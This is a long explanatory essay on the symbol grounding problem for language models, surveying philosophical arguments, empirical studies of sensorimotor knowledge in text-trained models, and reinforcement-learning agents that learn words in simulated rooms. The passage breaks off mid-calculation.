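# Grounding the words of language models through reinforcement learning and action in physical and virtual worlds

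## What it means for a word to be grounded

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol, such as a word, and what it stands for. English speakers have this connection for the word "key", so they can pick a key out of a drawer, tell it from a coin and open a door with it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns "key" from the words that surround it in enormous amounts of text. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the connection a model can learn from text alone. Some researchers try to supply whatever is missing by having the model follow instructions in a physical or simulated world and adjusting it according to the results. They usually do this with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by trial and error using rewards.

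### The dictionary and the room

The problem got its name from the psychologist Stevan Harnad. Suppose, wrote Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, that you had to learn Chinese as a second language with nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You look up one string of characters and find more characters, so you look those up too, and you never reach anything except further characters. Harnad called this version difficult, and no worse than that, because cryptologists manage something close to it with ancient languages and secret codes. They already have a first language and a fair idea of what people write about. The second version removes that help. Someone who has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary has no meanings to start from, and this Harnad thought impossible. More reading matter would not help either: a footnote extends the claim to the whole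 of Chinese literature, computer programs included. (Developers now train language models on something rather like that, and whether Harnad was right about it is still in dispute.)

Harnad was criticizing the symbolic AI of his time. He defined a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for combining them. The rules operate only on the shapes, yet people can interpret the whole system as being about something. That interpretation exists only in people's heads, and Harnad asked how it could become intrinsic to the system.

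Harnad's own answer starts from two abilities. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs are the same and, if they differ, by how much. To identify is to give one name to every member of a category and to nothing else. Identification is harder because it takes a detector for the features that separate the category's members, such as keys, from anything a system might confuse with them. Harnad expected systems to learn most such detectors from experience, probably with neural networks. The names attached to the detectors would be the elementary words, and combinations of those would supply the rest of the language. He rejected the reply that a symbol system needs only a camera and other peripherals to connect it to the world, because picking out the right objects through the camera is most of the problem. He set motor skills aside in 1990, assuming that his account of the senses would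 carry over to them, so work on agents that learn by acting has to explain how motor skills contribute to grounding.

Harnad introduced his dictionary alongside an older thought experiment, the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself executing by hand a program that answers questions in Chinese so well that no Chinese speaker could tell its answers from a native speaker's. He knows no Chinese and understands none of the exchange. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands none of it either, because it does nothing that he does not do.

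Harnad treats Searle's Chinese room as an instance of the symbol grounding problem, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes the two. Searle asks about understanding, which he leaves unexplained, while Harnad asks how symbols inside a system can mean something, whether or not the system understands. Searle's argument also applies to neural networks and casts doubt on real artificial intelligence in general, whereas Harnad confined his criticism to symbolic systems and thought the problem could be solved.

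*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on Searle's argument, the room would still not understand Chinese if it had cameras and microphones. Harnad thinks a solution starts with the ability to pick things out through the senses. A robot experiment can therefore help answer Harnad's question, but it is hard to see what experiment could help answer Searle's. Harnad himself conceded that a system able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to might still lack subjective meaning.

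### From symbols to vectors

A language model predicts text with a neural network rather than by following explicit rules about symbols. It first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through the network's layers, which adjust each one according to its context. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the network's parameters (more than a hundred billion in a model like GPT-3) to make that token more likely in that context and the others less likely. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "red" is close to the vector for "blue".

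In 1990 Harnad counted it as an advantage of neural networks that the symbol grounding problem did not apply to them, but he had in mind networks that receive sensory input. A text-only language model receives none, and its vectors summarise statistical relations between tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that replacing discrete symbols with continuous numbers does not by itself connect them to anything outside language, and they call this new version of the problem the vector grounding problem. Any link between the model's vector for "key" and actual keys has to go through people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes how things and events shape what people do, and how what people do shapes their language. That language becomes training data, which shape the model's parameters. It is an open question how much of the link to the world is preserved through these steps.

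### Four senses of grounding in one instruction

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a small simulated room on instructions such as "put the red key next to the box". To follow this instruction, an agent must reach the key, pick it up, reach the box and drop the key beside it. The paper distinguishes direct grounding, grounding transfer and functional grounding. The notion of referential grounding comes from philosophy.

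*Direct grounding* ties a word to something the agent can perceive or do. For a robot with a camera and a gripper, "red" is tied to a range of colours in the image, "key" and "box" to shapes, and "pick up" to moving the arm and closing the gripper.

*Grounding transfer* gives a new word meaning by defining it through words that are already grounded. Suppose a robot can go to things, pick them up and drop them, but has never encountered the phrase "put next to". It is told that to put X next to Y is to go to X, pick it up, go to Y and drop X there. If the robot can now carry out the instruction, the new phrase is connected to the world through the old words. Harnad writes in *Language writ large* (2025), a paper on ChatGPT in the form of a dialogue with it, that "[g]rounding cannot be indirect all the way down". Some words must therefore be grounded without being defined through others.

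An agent has *functional grounding* in an environment when it uses words in a way that fits how that environment behaves, so that the words help it reach goals there. A robot that points correctly to the key and the box would still lack it if, for example, it tried to drop the key before picking it up. Harnad holds that the grounding problem concerns only content words, such as "cat", which have referents. Grammarians usually class prepositions as function words, like "if", but an agent that gets "next to" wrong will fail a task that depends on it. Functional grounding covers "next to" because it concerns how words are used. It also depends on the environment. On a grid "next to" may mean the adjoining square, and on a kitchen table it may mean anything within a hand's breadth, so an agent that has mastered the phrase on the grid may not have mastered it on the table.

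A word or an internal state is *referentially grounded* when it is about a particular thing in the world, as "Paris" is about the city. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires both that the state carry information about the thing and that a history of selection, such as training, have given it the function of carrying that information.

If the box stood in the same corner of the room throughout training, an agent could collect every reward by taking the key to that corner, while its internal state for "the box" tracked only the corner. If the box were then moved, the agent would go to the wrong place. The state was arguably never about the box, although nothing in training would have distinguished tracking the box from tracking the corner.

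Direct grounding does not guarantee referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that tying a word to a sensory representation, such as an image of a key, connects two things inside the system without explaining what makes the image about a key. The objection seems strongest against a system that only pairs words with pictures, whereas an agent that reaches for the key and misses receives a correction from outside the system. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to this position. They suggest that training vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into motor commands, preserves some internal states because those states help the models choose actions that succeed.

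### Learning from reward and learning by copying

Harnad writes that people learn to recognise the members of a category by trying to do the right thing with them, such as eating or naming them, and noticing whether it worked. He gives reinforcement learning as an example of this process.

RL turns this into a loop. The environment, which is the world the agent acts in, sends an observation, such as a camera image or a written description of what is in view. The agent also has its goal, here the sentence about the key. Its policy, usually a neural network, uses the observation and goal to assign a probability to each available action. The simulated room that Carta and colleagues used has six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle (which opens or closes a door). The agent samples one action from these probabilities. The environment then changes by its own rules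 and returns a new observation and a reward, a number the agent is trained to increase. Rewards in this room are sparse, so the agent may take many actions before it receives one.

That makes it hard to say which actions deserve the credit. Walking to the key earned nothing at the time, and neither did picking it up. RL algorithms commonly deal with this by learning a value estimate alongside the policy. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

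$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, $r_2$ is the reward for the one after it, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the only reward is 1 for the tenth action, the final drop, then the value is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, at the start and 1 just before the drop.

Suppose the agent stands in front of the key and estimates the value of its situation at 0.4. It picks the key up, gets no reward, and estimates the value of the new situation at 0.6. Discounted by one step, that is 0.54, which is still more than 0.4, so picking up the key went better than expected. The update changes the policy's parameters to make that action more likely in that situation, and it makes actions that went worse than expected less likely. When the policy is itself a language model, those parameters include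 the ones that process the words of the instruction, so a reward for moving a key can change what the model does with the word "key".

Behavioural cloning trains a policy without a reward, using recordings of a person or program carrying out the task. The policy learns to give a high probability to the recorded action in each recorded situation. For a language model, this is next-token prediction with actions as the text to predict. Every step has a recorded action to match, so there is no need to work out which actions led to a reward, and a robot can learn without the damage that trial and error might cause. But skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A cloned policy that drops the key one square short of the box may be in a situation that none of its recordings cover. The policy also never acts during training, so it can't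 learn from its own failed actions.

Cloning can still produce direct grounding in the sense given above if the recordings pair words with camera images and movements, but it lacks Harnad's feedback from success and failure. Developers can also combine the two methods by cloning first, to get a policy that works some of the time, and then continuing with RL.

### What counts as a body

Researchers apply the word "embodied" to a robot arm on a bench, a simulated humanoid, and a video game avatar controlled only by key presses. All three observe their world from a position within it, and their actions change both that world and what they observe next.

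In *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) define an embodied agent as one whose body takes an active part in how it perceives and learns. Having a physical form is not enough, since most machines have one. They also distinguish grounding to an environment from grounding to a body. A humanoid robot and a four-legged one need very different movements to follow the same instruction to open the same door.

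Incao and colleagues also deny that a link to the world is enough for meaning. In their example, someone who knows no Aramaic is shown an Aramaic word and then the object it names. If the object is wholly unfamiliar, it is just one more symbol to that person. The example is good evidence that pointing at an object is not enough. It is less clear that it applies to someone who has spent a week using the object, and Incao and colleagues themselves place the source of meaning in that kind of contact. They also object to language models that steer a robot's body like a puppet. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, although they hold that reference does not require a body at all. A model that merely passes commands to a separate controller gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves.

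Agents in text-only worlds, such as those that Carta and colleagues trained, are a borderline case. They read a description of a room and answer with a command. The room has its own state and rules, so an agent can be wrong about it and find out. An ordinary chatbot in training has no such world, since its next state is just the previous text plus one more token. By the definition above, words can acquire functional grounding in a text world, relative to that world. Action words arguably also get a thin form of direct grounding, because the command "pick up" makes the agent pick up an object. The word "red" gets no direct grounding, because the agent receives only the word, after the program that writes the descriptions has already done the discriminating and identifying that Harnad put at the centre of the problem. Such an agent can learn to bring the red key to the box every time without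 any information about what red looks like.

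## What language models learn from text and what is left for action to teach

A language model can learn a good deal about red from text, before it acts on anything. People write that strawberries and stop signs are red, and they probably mention red alongside orange more often than alongside green, so a model can learn which colours resemble each other without being trained on images. Participants in the dispute over grounding accept this, but they disagree about whether the model's word "red" refers to the colour in its own right or only for the people who read the model's output. Researchers have also measured how much of people's sensory and bodily knowledge gets into text, which is a separate question.

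### The argument that models borrow their meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, gives the best-known version of the argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each castaway will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has no idea what a coconut is, fails to give a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression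 and what its speaker intends to communicate. They think a learner who has only the expressions cannot work out the intentions behind them.

The story contains both a prediction and a claim about meaning. The prediction is that a learner of patterns will eventually be found out, and it has held up poorly. Current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, so in their version of the story the castaways never notice the switch. The claim about meaning does not depend on anyone noticing. Even if every message is useful, one can still think that the messages mean something only because a castaway who knows English is reading them.

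Harnad's argument rests on the difference between direct and indirect grounding. He accepts that people ground most of their words indirectly, through definitions and descriptions, but he estimates that around a thousand words need direct grounding, and a text-only model has none of these. *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023) answers a correspondent who objects that people blind from birth know a lot about colour only from what sighted people tell them, and that language models might likewise be grounded in other people's experience. Harnad replies that blind people ground what they hear in their own experience of touching, hearing and moving, not in the experience of the sighted, and that this gives them enough words to understand the rest. If he is right, blind people show how much a learner can gain from language after acquiring some directly grounded words, but they are not evidence that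 a learner can do without such words.

In a later note, Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, insists that the trial and error by which people learn categories takes movement as well as sensation. A language model that converses as well as a person without any such learning is, in his view, cheating on the Turing test with an enormous set of crib notes. He also accepts a consequence that sounds odd at first: a model can teach new words to a person or a robot that already has a grounded vocabulary, although its own words have no grounding at all. (A printed dictionary does the same.)

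The note was a response to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, who put the argument in formal terms. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. In a situation $h$, a person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which yields a set of propositions $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. Or the person can write a prompt, let a model produce some text, and interpret that, which yields $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The model succeeds in that situation if

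$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

that is, if it adds nothing that an ideally well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable texts. Anything it does add is a hallucination. One of their examples is the chatbot of the airline Air Canada, which told a customer about a refund rule that the company's own policy did not contain.

In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, an arrow for experience runs from people straight to the world, but no such arrow starts from the model. A human reader also takes the last step on the model's route, from a string of text to a claim about the world. On this view, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital of France. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models avoid the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded.

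This explains fairly well why models are so often right about things they have never encountered. But Floridi and colleagues set a standard so demanding that agents that act also fail it. They object that robots, and the agents that Carta and colleagues trained, process digital representations of sensor data and do not experience the world. A human brain also receives only nerve signals, so the difference has to lie in the experience itself. That brings the argument close to Searle's question about understanding, which no robot experiment seems able to settle. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensing and moving could ever count. Harnad is more encouraging. He thinks a language model would have a chance if it were also an autonomous robot that could recognise and handle what its basic words refer to.

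### The argument that text can be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach the opposite conclusion about reference by asking what makes any internal state, in an animal or a machine, about something. Their two conditions, information and a history of selection, come from teleosemantics, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on the function it acquired through evolution, learning or another kind of selection.

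Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke does not represent fire. One sign of this is that smoke can't misrepresent fire. By contrast, evolution kept certain neurons in the brain area V1 because they respond to edges in the visual scene, so detecting edges is their function. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene. Information alone does not allow for such mistakes, which is why the theory adds a history of selection.

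Text-only models meet the requirement about information fairly easily, because a state in the model can carry information about coconuts through the people who write about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also depend on indirect links, for instance when they learn about quarks or ancient cities. They concede that a text-only model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends on such links for everything.

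It is harder to show that a model's internal states were selected for carrying information about the world. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict the next token, so a sceptic can say that its states have only the function of predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to human-feedback training to fill this gap. In this training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Suppose the judges care only about factual accuracy, and two equally fluent answers differ over whether uranium is denser than lead. The judges choose the correct answer, that uranium is denser, and the adjustment strengthens whatever internal states led to it. Those states then persist because they carry information about uranium, and not only because they help to produce likely sentences. If the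 model later gets uranium's density wrong, it has made an error about uranium. The states can have the function of carrying this information even if they often perform it badly.

The example depends heavily on the judges. Real judges learned most of what they know from reading, and fluent falsehoods sometimes fool them. Training on their choices may therefore select states that track what people believe about uranium, or what sounds convincing. As long as beliefs and facts agree, nothing in the training distinguishes tracking one from tracking the other. The agent that learned to take the key to the corner, rather than to the box, had the same problem. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it behaves as they want. Perhaps the two don't differ in whether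 they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some states are about things in the world, and they deny that this implies a mind or any understanding of language.

Floridi and colleagues object instead that any tracking of the world in a language model is parasitic on the grounding in its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this dependence and deny that it matters, because their conditions allow information to arrive through other people. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether a language model can acquire reference through testimony. If a child can acquire it this way when learning about Julius Caesar, it is hard to say why a language model can't. Harnad, however, thinks testimony works only for hearers with some direct grounding of their own, so on his view a language model can't acquire reference this way.

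The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference training is a fairly marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if it were what gave their words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since many simple organisms have internal states with content. The reply works, but it commits them to an awkward consequence, which they openly accept. They imagine an untrained model whose random initial parameters happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers to every question, but on their theory its words would refer to nothing until further training gave it a history. It follows that no test of what a model says can establish by itself whether its words refer.

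Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction can sometimes ground a model's words without human feedback. There are far more ways of describing situations than there are situations, so a network that has to predict many descriptions may do better by representing the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello without being given a board or the rules. It developed internal states that encode what is on each square, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because conversation lacks Othello's fixed board and strict rules.

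They support their claim that bodies and images are not needed with a thought experiment. Imagine that millions of people carry brain implants from birth that record everything they perceive and every movement they make, and that a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its words would have rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, yet it would have learned entirely from records of what other people did, as a language model does. So sensory data do not automatically give words reference. A body does not automatically do so either. In SayCan, a robot system from Google, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that the robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model.

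Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a body can help when training does change the model. Their example is RT-2, a Google system that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It is a weaker example than they suggest, because RT-2 learned its movements from recorded demonstrations, which put it in much the same position during training as the network that learned from the implants. Their argument fits an agent trained by reinforcement learning better, because the outcomes of the agent's own actions determine which internal states are kept.

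Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the only one of their five notions of grounding that matters here, but rejects their solution and holds that the problem remains unsolved.

### Thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether something that could not sense at all could still think. Many philosophers have traditionally answered no, a view summed up in the scholastic maxim that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. But in the eleventh century Avicenna imagined a person created fully formed and floating in a void, with no sensations, and held that this person would still be aware of existing.

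Chalmers sides with Avicenna. He argues that a "pure thinker" with no senses could in principle reason, for example about logic and mathematics, but would face serious limits. It could perhaps work out that colours form a system in which red is closer to orange than to green, but it is hard to see how it could think of red as someone who has seen it can. Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses does not show that they don't think, though he does not claim that they do.

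This leaves much of Harnad's position standing, because Harnad is mainly concerned with words for things that people can perceive and handle. It does count against a broader claim that one often hears, that a system without a body has no genuine concepts of any kind. Whoever makes that claim has to explain what a body contributes to the concept of a prime number. (There are answers, such as that people first learn to count by pointing at things, but an answer about how children learn is not yet an answer about what every thinker needs.)

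### Experience as a source of ability

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton also call for AI systems to learn from experience, but they are concerned less with meaning than with the limits of human data. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality text on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition not in it. A system that imitates human reasoning also inherits human mistakes. A system trained on the thought of a thousand years ago would explain physical events as people did then. To find out that those explanations were wrong, it would have to make predictions, try things and see what happened.

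Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn over long periods from their own actions and the consequences. They argue that the reward should also come from those consequences, and they criticise the way developers use human feedback. A judge who reads two cake recipes and picks the better one is predicting how the cakes will turn out. An agent trained on such choices can't discover a recipe that is better than the judges realise. If somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the feedback still comes from a human, but it depends on how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded.

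Their evidence includes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in a formal language a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated about a hundred million more by trial and error with the proof checker.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human judges' choices can ground a language model, while Silver and Sutton argue that such training cuts it off from the world. The two views are compatible because they answer different questions. A judge's choice between two sentences about uranium may be enough to make one of the model's internal states be about uranium, even though a model trained on such choices will never learn more about uranium than its judges and its text can teach it. But using "grounded" for both words and rewards makes it easy to confuse the two claims.

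### What text-trained models know about colour, space and movement

Colour was an early test because researchers can compare the structure of perceived colours with the structure of a model's vectors. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words' vectors in several text-only models with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly follows how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Liétard and colleagues (2021), cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière, found a similar result for geography. Every language model they tested did better than chance at encoding the coordinates of cities and at telling which countries share a border, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

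In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick gave models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 a small grid drawn in text characters, with one square marked and a word such as "left" for its position. After a few such examples, they tested whether a model could label positions the examples had not covered, such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the red, green and blue values that computers use to represent colours. Small models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded. It also coped when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, which it could hardly have memorised, but did much worse when they assigned the words at random.

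These models are old now, but the result matters for training agents. It suggests that if a model has already learned from text how a family of words relate to each other, connecting a few of them to something outside language may be enough for it to work out what the rest refer to. The grids and colour numbers were themselves text, however, so the experiment shows how few connections might be needed but didn't connect any words to actual colours or places.

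Later work covers far more of the vocabulary. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 dimensions in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven dimensions are fairly general, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture something is. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern actions with parts of the body such as the hands, mouth and torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models and ran each four times. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

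People do not agree perfectly with each other about such things, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as their benchmark. For 16 of the 28 combinations of model and general dimension, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agree with each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. On actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other, so the gap on movement is not the same for every model. Xu and colleagues also compared which words were similar for the models and for people, using all the dimensions of a domain together. By that measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were only slightly worse on the senses than on the general dimensions, but much worse on movement. PaLM and Gemini were about equally poor on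 the senses and movement.

GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on dimensions that people's ratings linked more closely to vision. The strength of this link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between dimensions, compared with 26% for Gemini over PaLM. This suggests that images helped, but it is not conclusive because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

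Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be so hard to learn from text because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body more than knowledge of, say, colour does. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because finding or writing better text could fix the first problem.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate set of 1,572. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity among words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.577. It improved the match on movement as well, from 0.105 to 0.345, even though the Dutch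 ratings covered only the senses. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so part of what the model learned was how to do the rating task.

GPT-4o-mini made these gains without a body. Harnad and Floridi would presumably argue that it got bodily knowledge indirectly, from the people who supplied the ratings. But if training on ratings of 2,358 words can make up most of the difference, then a model can do well on this kind of test without direct grounding, and a good score can't be evidence of it. The results also cast some doubt on the idea that images repair visual knowledge. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, yet before the extra training its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with the human ratings.

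Newer and much larger models are better at rating words, but not at everything the ratings are supposed to measure. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its main experiments used abstract words such as "justice", so it does not directly repeat Xu and colleagues' study. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and the best model's correlation with human ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people.

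Chlapanis and colleagues also asked models to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. Another language model then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and plain verbal association. They correlated how often people and models gave each kind of answer to each word. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with 235 other words, the corresponding correlations were 0.37 and 0.92. The results hardly changed when they sorted some of the answers by hand.

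The models relied on verbal associations much more than people do and mentioned feelings much less. They mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people, but for different words. Neither greater size nor training on images closed the gap, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled people. These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' earlier finding that models do well on emotional dimensions, because that study asked for ratings. It seems that a model can give a sensible answer about how "justice" relates to feelings when asked, but rarely brings feelings up unprompted. That may reflect a lack of experience. Chlapanis and colleagues mention that it may instead be a habit of these chatbots, which share much of their training data.

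### What competence does and does not settle

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, suggests a test for how much these findings should change the mind of someone who holds one of the philosophical positions. If the concepts in a text-only model and a grounded one do not measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand. If they do differ, the two can't be equally good models of the human mind. By this test, the studies provide a fair amount of evidence against both the idea that text preserves nothing of how the world is arranged and the idea that a text-only model has the same concepts as a person. Among ordinary words, the difference from human concepts is clearest for those about movement.

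Rating scores cannot show whether a model's words refer to anything. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, two models with identical scores can differ in reference because their histories differ. Harnad would regard even a perfect set of ratings as more words, and Floridi and colleagues would add that human readers supply the meaning of those words. A low score is also weak evidence that a model's words fail to refer, since a person with no sense of smell would rate flowers oddly and still use the word "rose" to refer to roses.

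Mathematics is the extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's language model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Every step is in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof makes it hard to maintain that a system needs a body to do original mathematics of the highest order, but it leaves open whether the system's words refer. Harnad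 described mathematics in 2023 as the manipulation of symbols by their shapes, which doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean, and he could say the same about this proof. Chalmers's pure thinker could do number theory. Silver and Sutton could point out that a proof checker's verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion, which makes it a good source of the rewards they recommend.

We can also learn little about keys and boxes from the proof, since it contains nothing to pick up, and general-purpose Gemini models still do poorly in video games they have not trained to play. The things an agent still has to learn are probably those people seldom write down, such as how far to reach, how hard to grip and what happens in a particular room when a door sticks. An agent that starts from a text-trained model does not have to learn from scratch that keys open doors, so it can spend its practice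 on these things. Harnad and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree more about how it should practise than their dispute suggests. Harnad wants the learner to be corrected by the things themselves, and Coelho Mollo and Millière want success and failure to shape the states that process the words. Both conditions rule out a robot whose language model does not change in response to what the robot does.

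## Designing the world and the reward from which an agent learns words

The designer of a training world decides what the agent observes (a written description, a grid of symbols or the pixels of a 3D scene), how much a single action does, when a reward arrives, and whether the policy starts as a blank network or as a language model. These decisions largely determine the cost of training and also influence what each word comes to mean for the agent. The influence on meaning is easiest to see in agents that start as blank networks, because everything they know about the word "red" comes from their training.

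### Learning words from pixels and reward

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an agent that started with no prior knowledge. In the simplest task, the agent starts at equal distances from two objects in a simulated room, which it sees only as pixels, and receives one word, such as "pencil", "blue", "striped" or "larger". It gets a reward of 1 for walking to the object that fits the word and −1 for walking to the other. The agent had to learn 59 such words. It first had to discover that objects differ from walls, how to steer towards an object, and that the word was related to the reward.

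The agent learned nothing from the reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned the vocabulary when Hermann and colleagues also trained the same network to make predictions, such as what the next image would be after an action and which instruction went with the current view. The network could learn from these predictions at every step, long before it earned rewards reliably. But in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained a similar agent in the same simulator, and it learned 56 words without extra predictions, although adding one made it learn faster. Their episodes lasted at most 100 steps rather than 300, which may have helped.

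Hermann and colleagues' agent also followed instructions containing new pairs of colour and shape words, even when it had met each word only in other pairs during training and never alone. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but was less reliable at applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours.

### What the reward leaves undecided

A program decides when to give the reward, and for an agent that starts untrained, the program's criterion is the only definition of a word it gets. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated room where "lift a helicopter" means raising the helicopter above half a metre for two seconds. An agent trained there gets no evidence that carrying something at knee height also counts as lifting. "Find a helicopter" means coming within two metres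 of it and looking at it for five time steps without lifting it.

Some tasks also let an agent earn the reward without understanding the words. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform with 19 levels of instructions about keys, balls, boxes and doors. On the easiest level, the room contains a single object, so an agent can succeed every time without reading the instruction.

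The case is harder when two properties always occur together. Suppose an agent faces two objects and receives the word "red", with rewards of 1 and −1 as above. Every red object in its training world is also a key, so the agent might be following any of three rules: go to anything red, go to any key, or go only to a red key. If its rule fits both objects or neither, it guesses and earns 0 on average. The table shows what each rule earns in four kinds of room.

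| Objects in the room | Anything red | Any key | Only a red key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red key, blue ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red key, blue key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ball, blue ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball, blue key | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If training contains only red keys and blue balls, the three rules earn the same reward, however many episodes the agent plays. Adding blue keys rules out "any key" but not "only a red key". To rule that out, the designer has to add red things that are not keys. The room with a red ball and a blue key is the most useful, because all three rules earn different amounts there. The same room also works for teaching the word "key". The agent sees the same scene but has to make the opposite choice, so it cannot succeed on both instructions without using the word.

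How many such rooms does training need? If they make up a share $p$ of the "red" episodes and the rest contain a red key and a blue ball, the average rewards are

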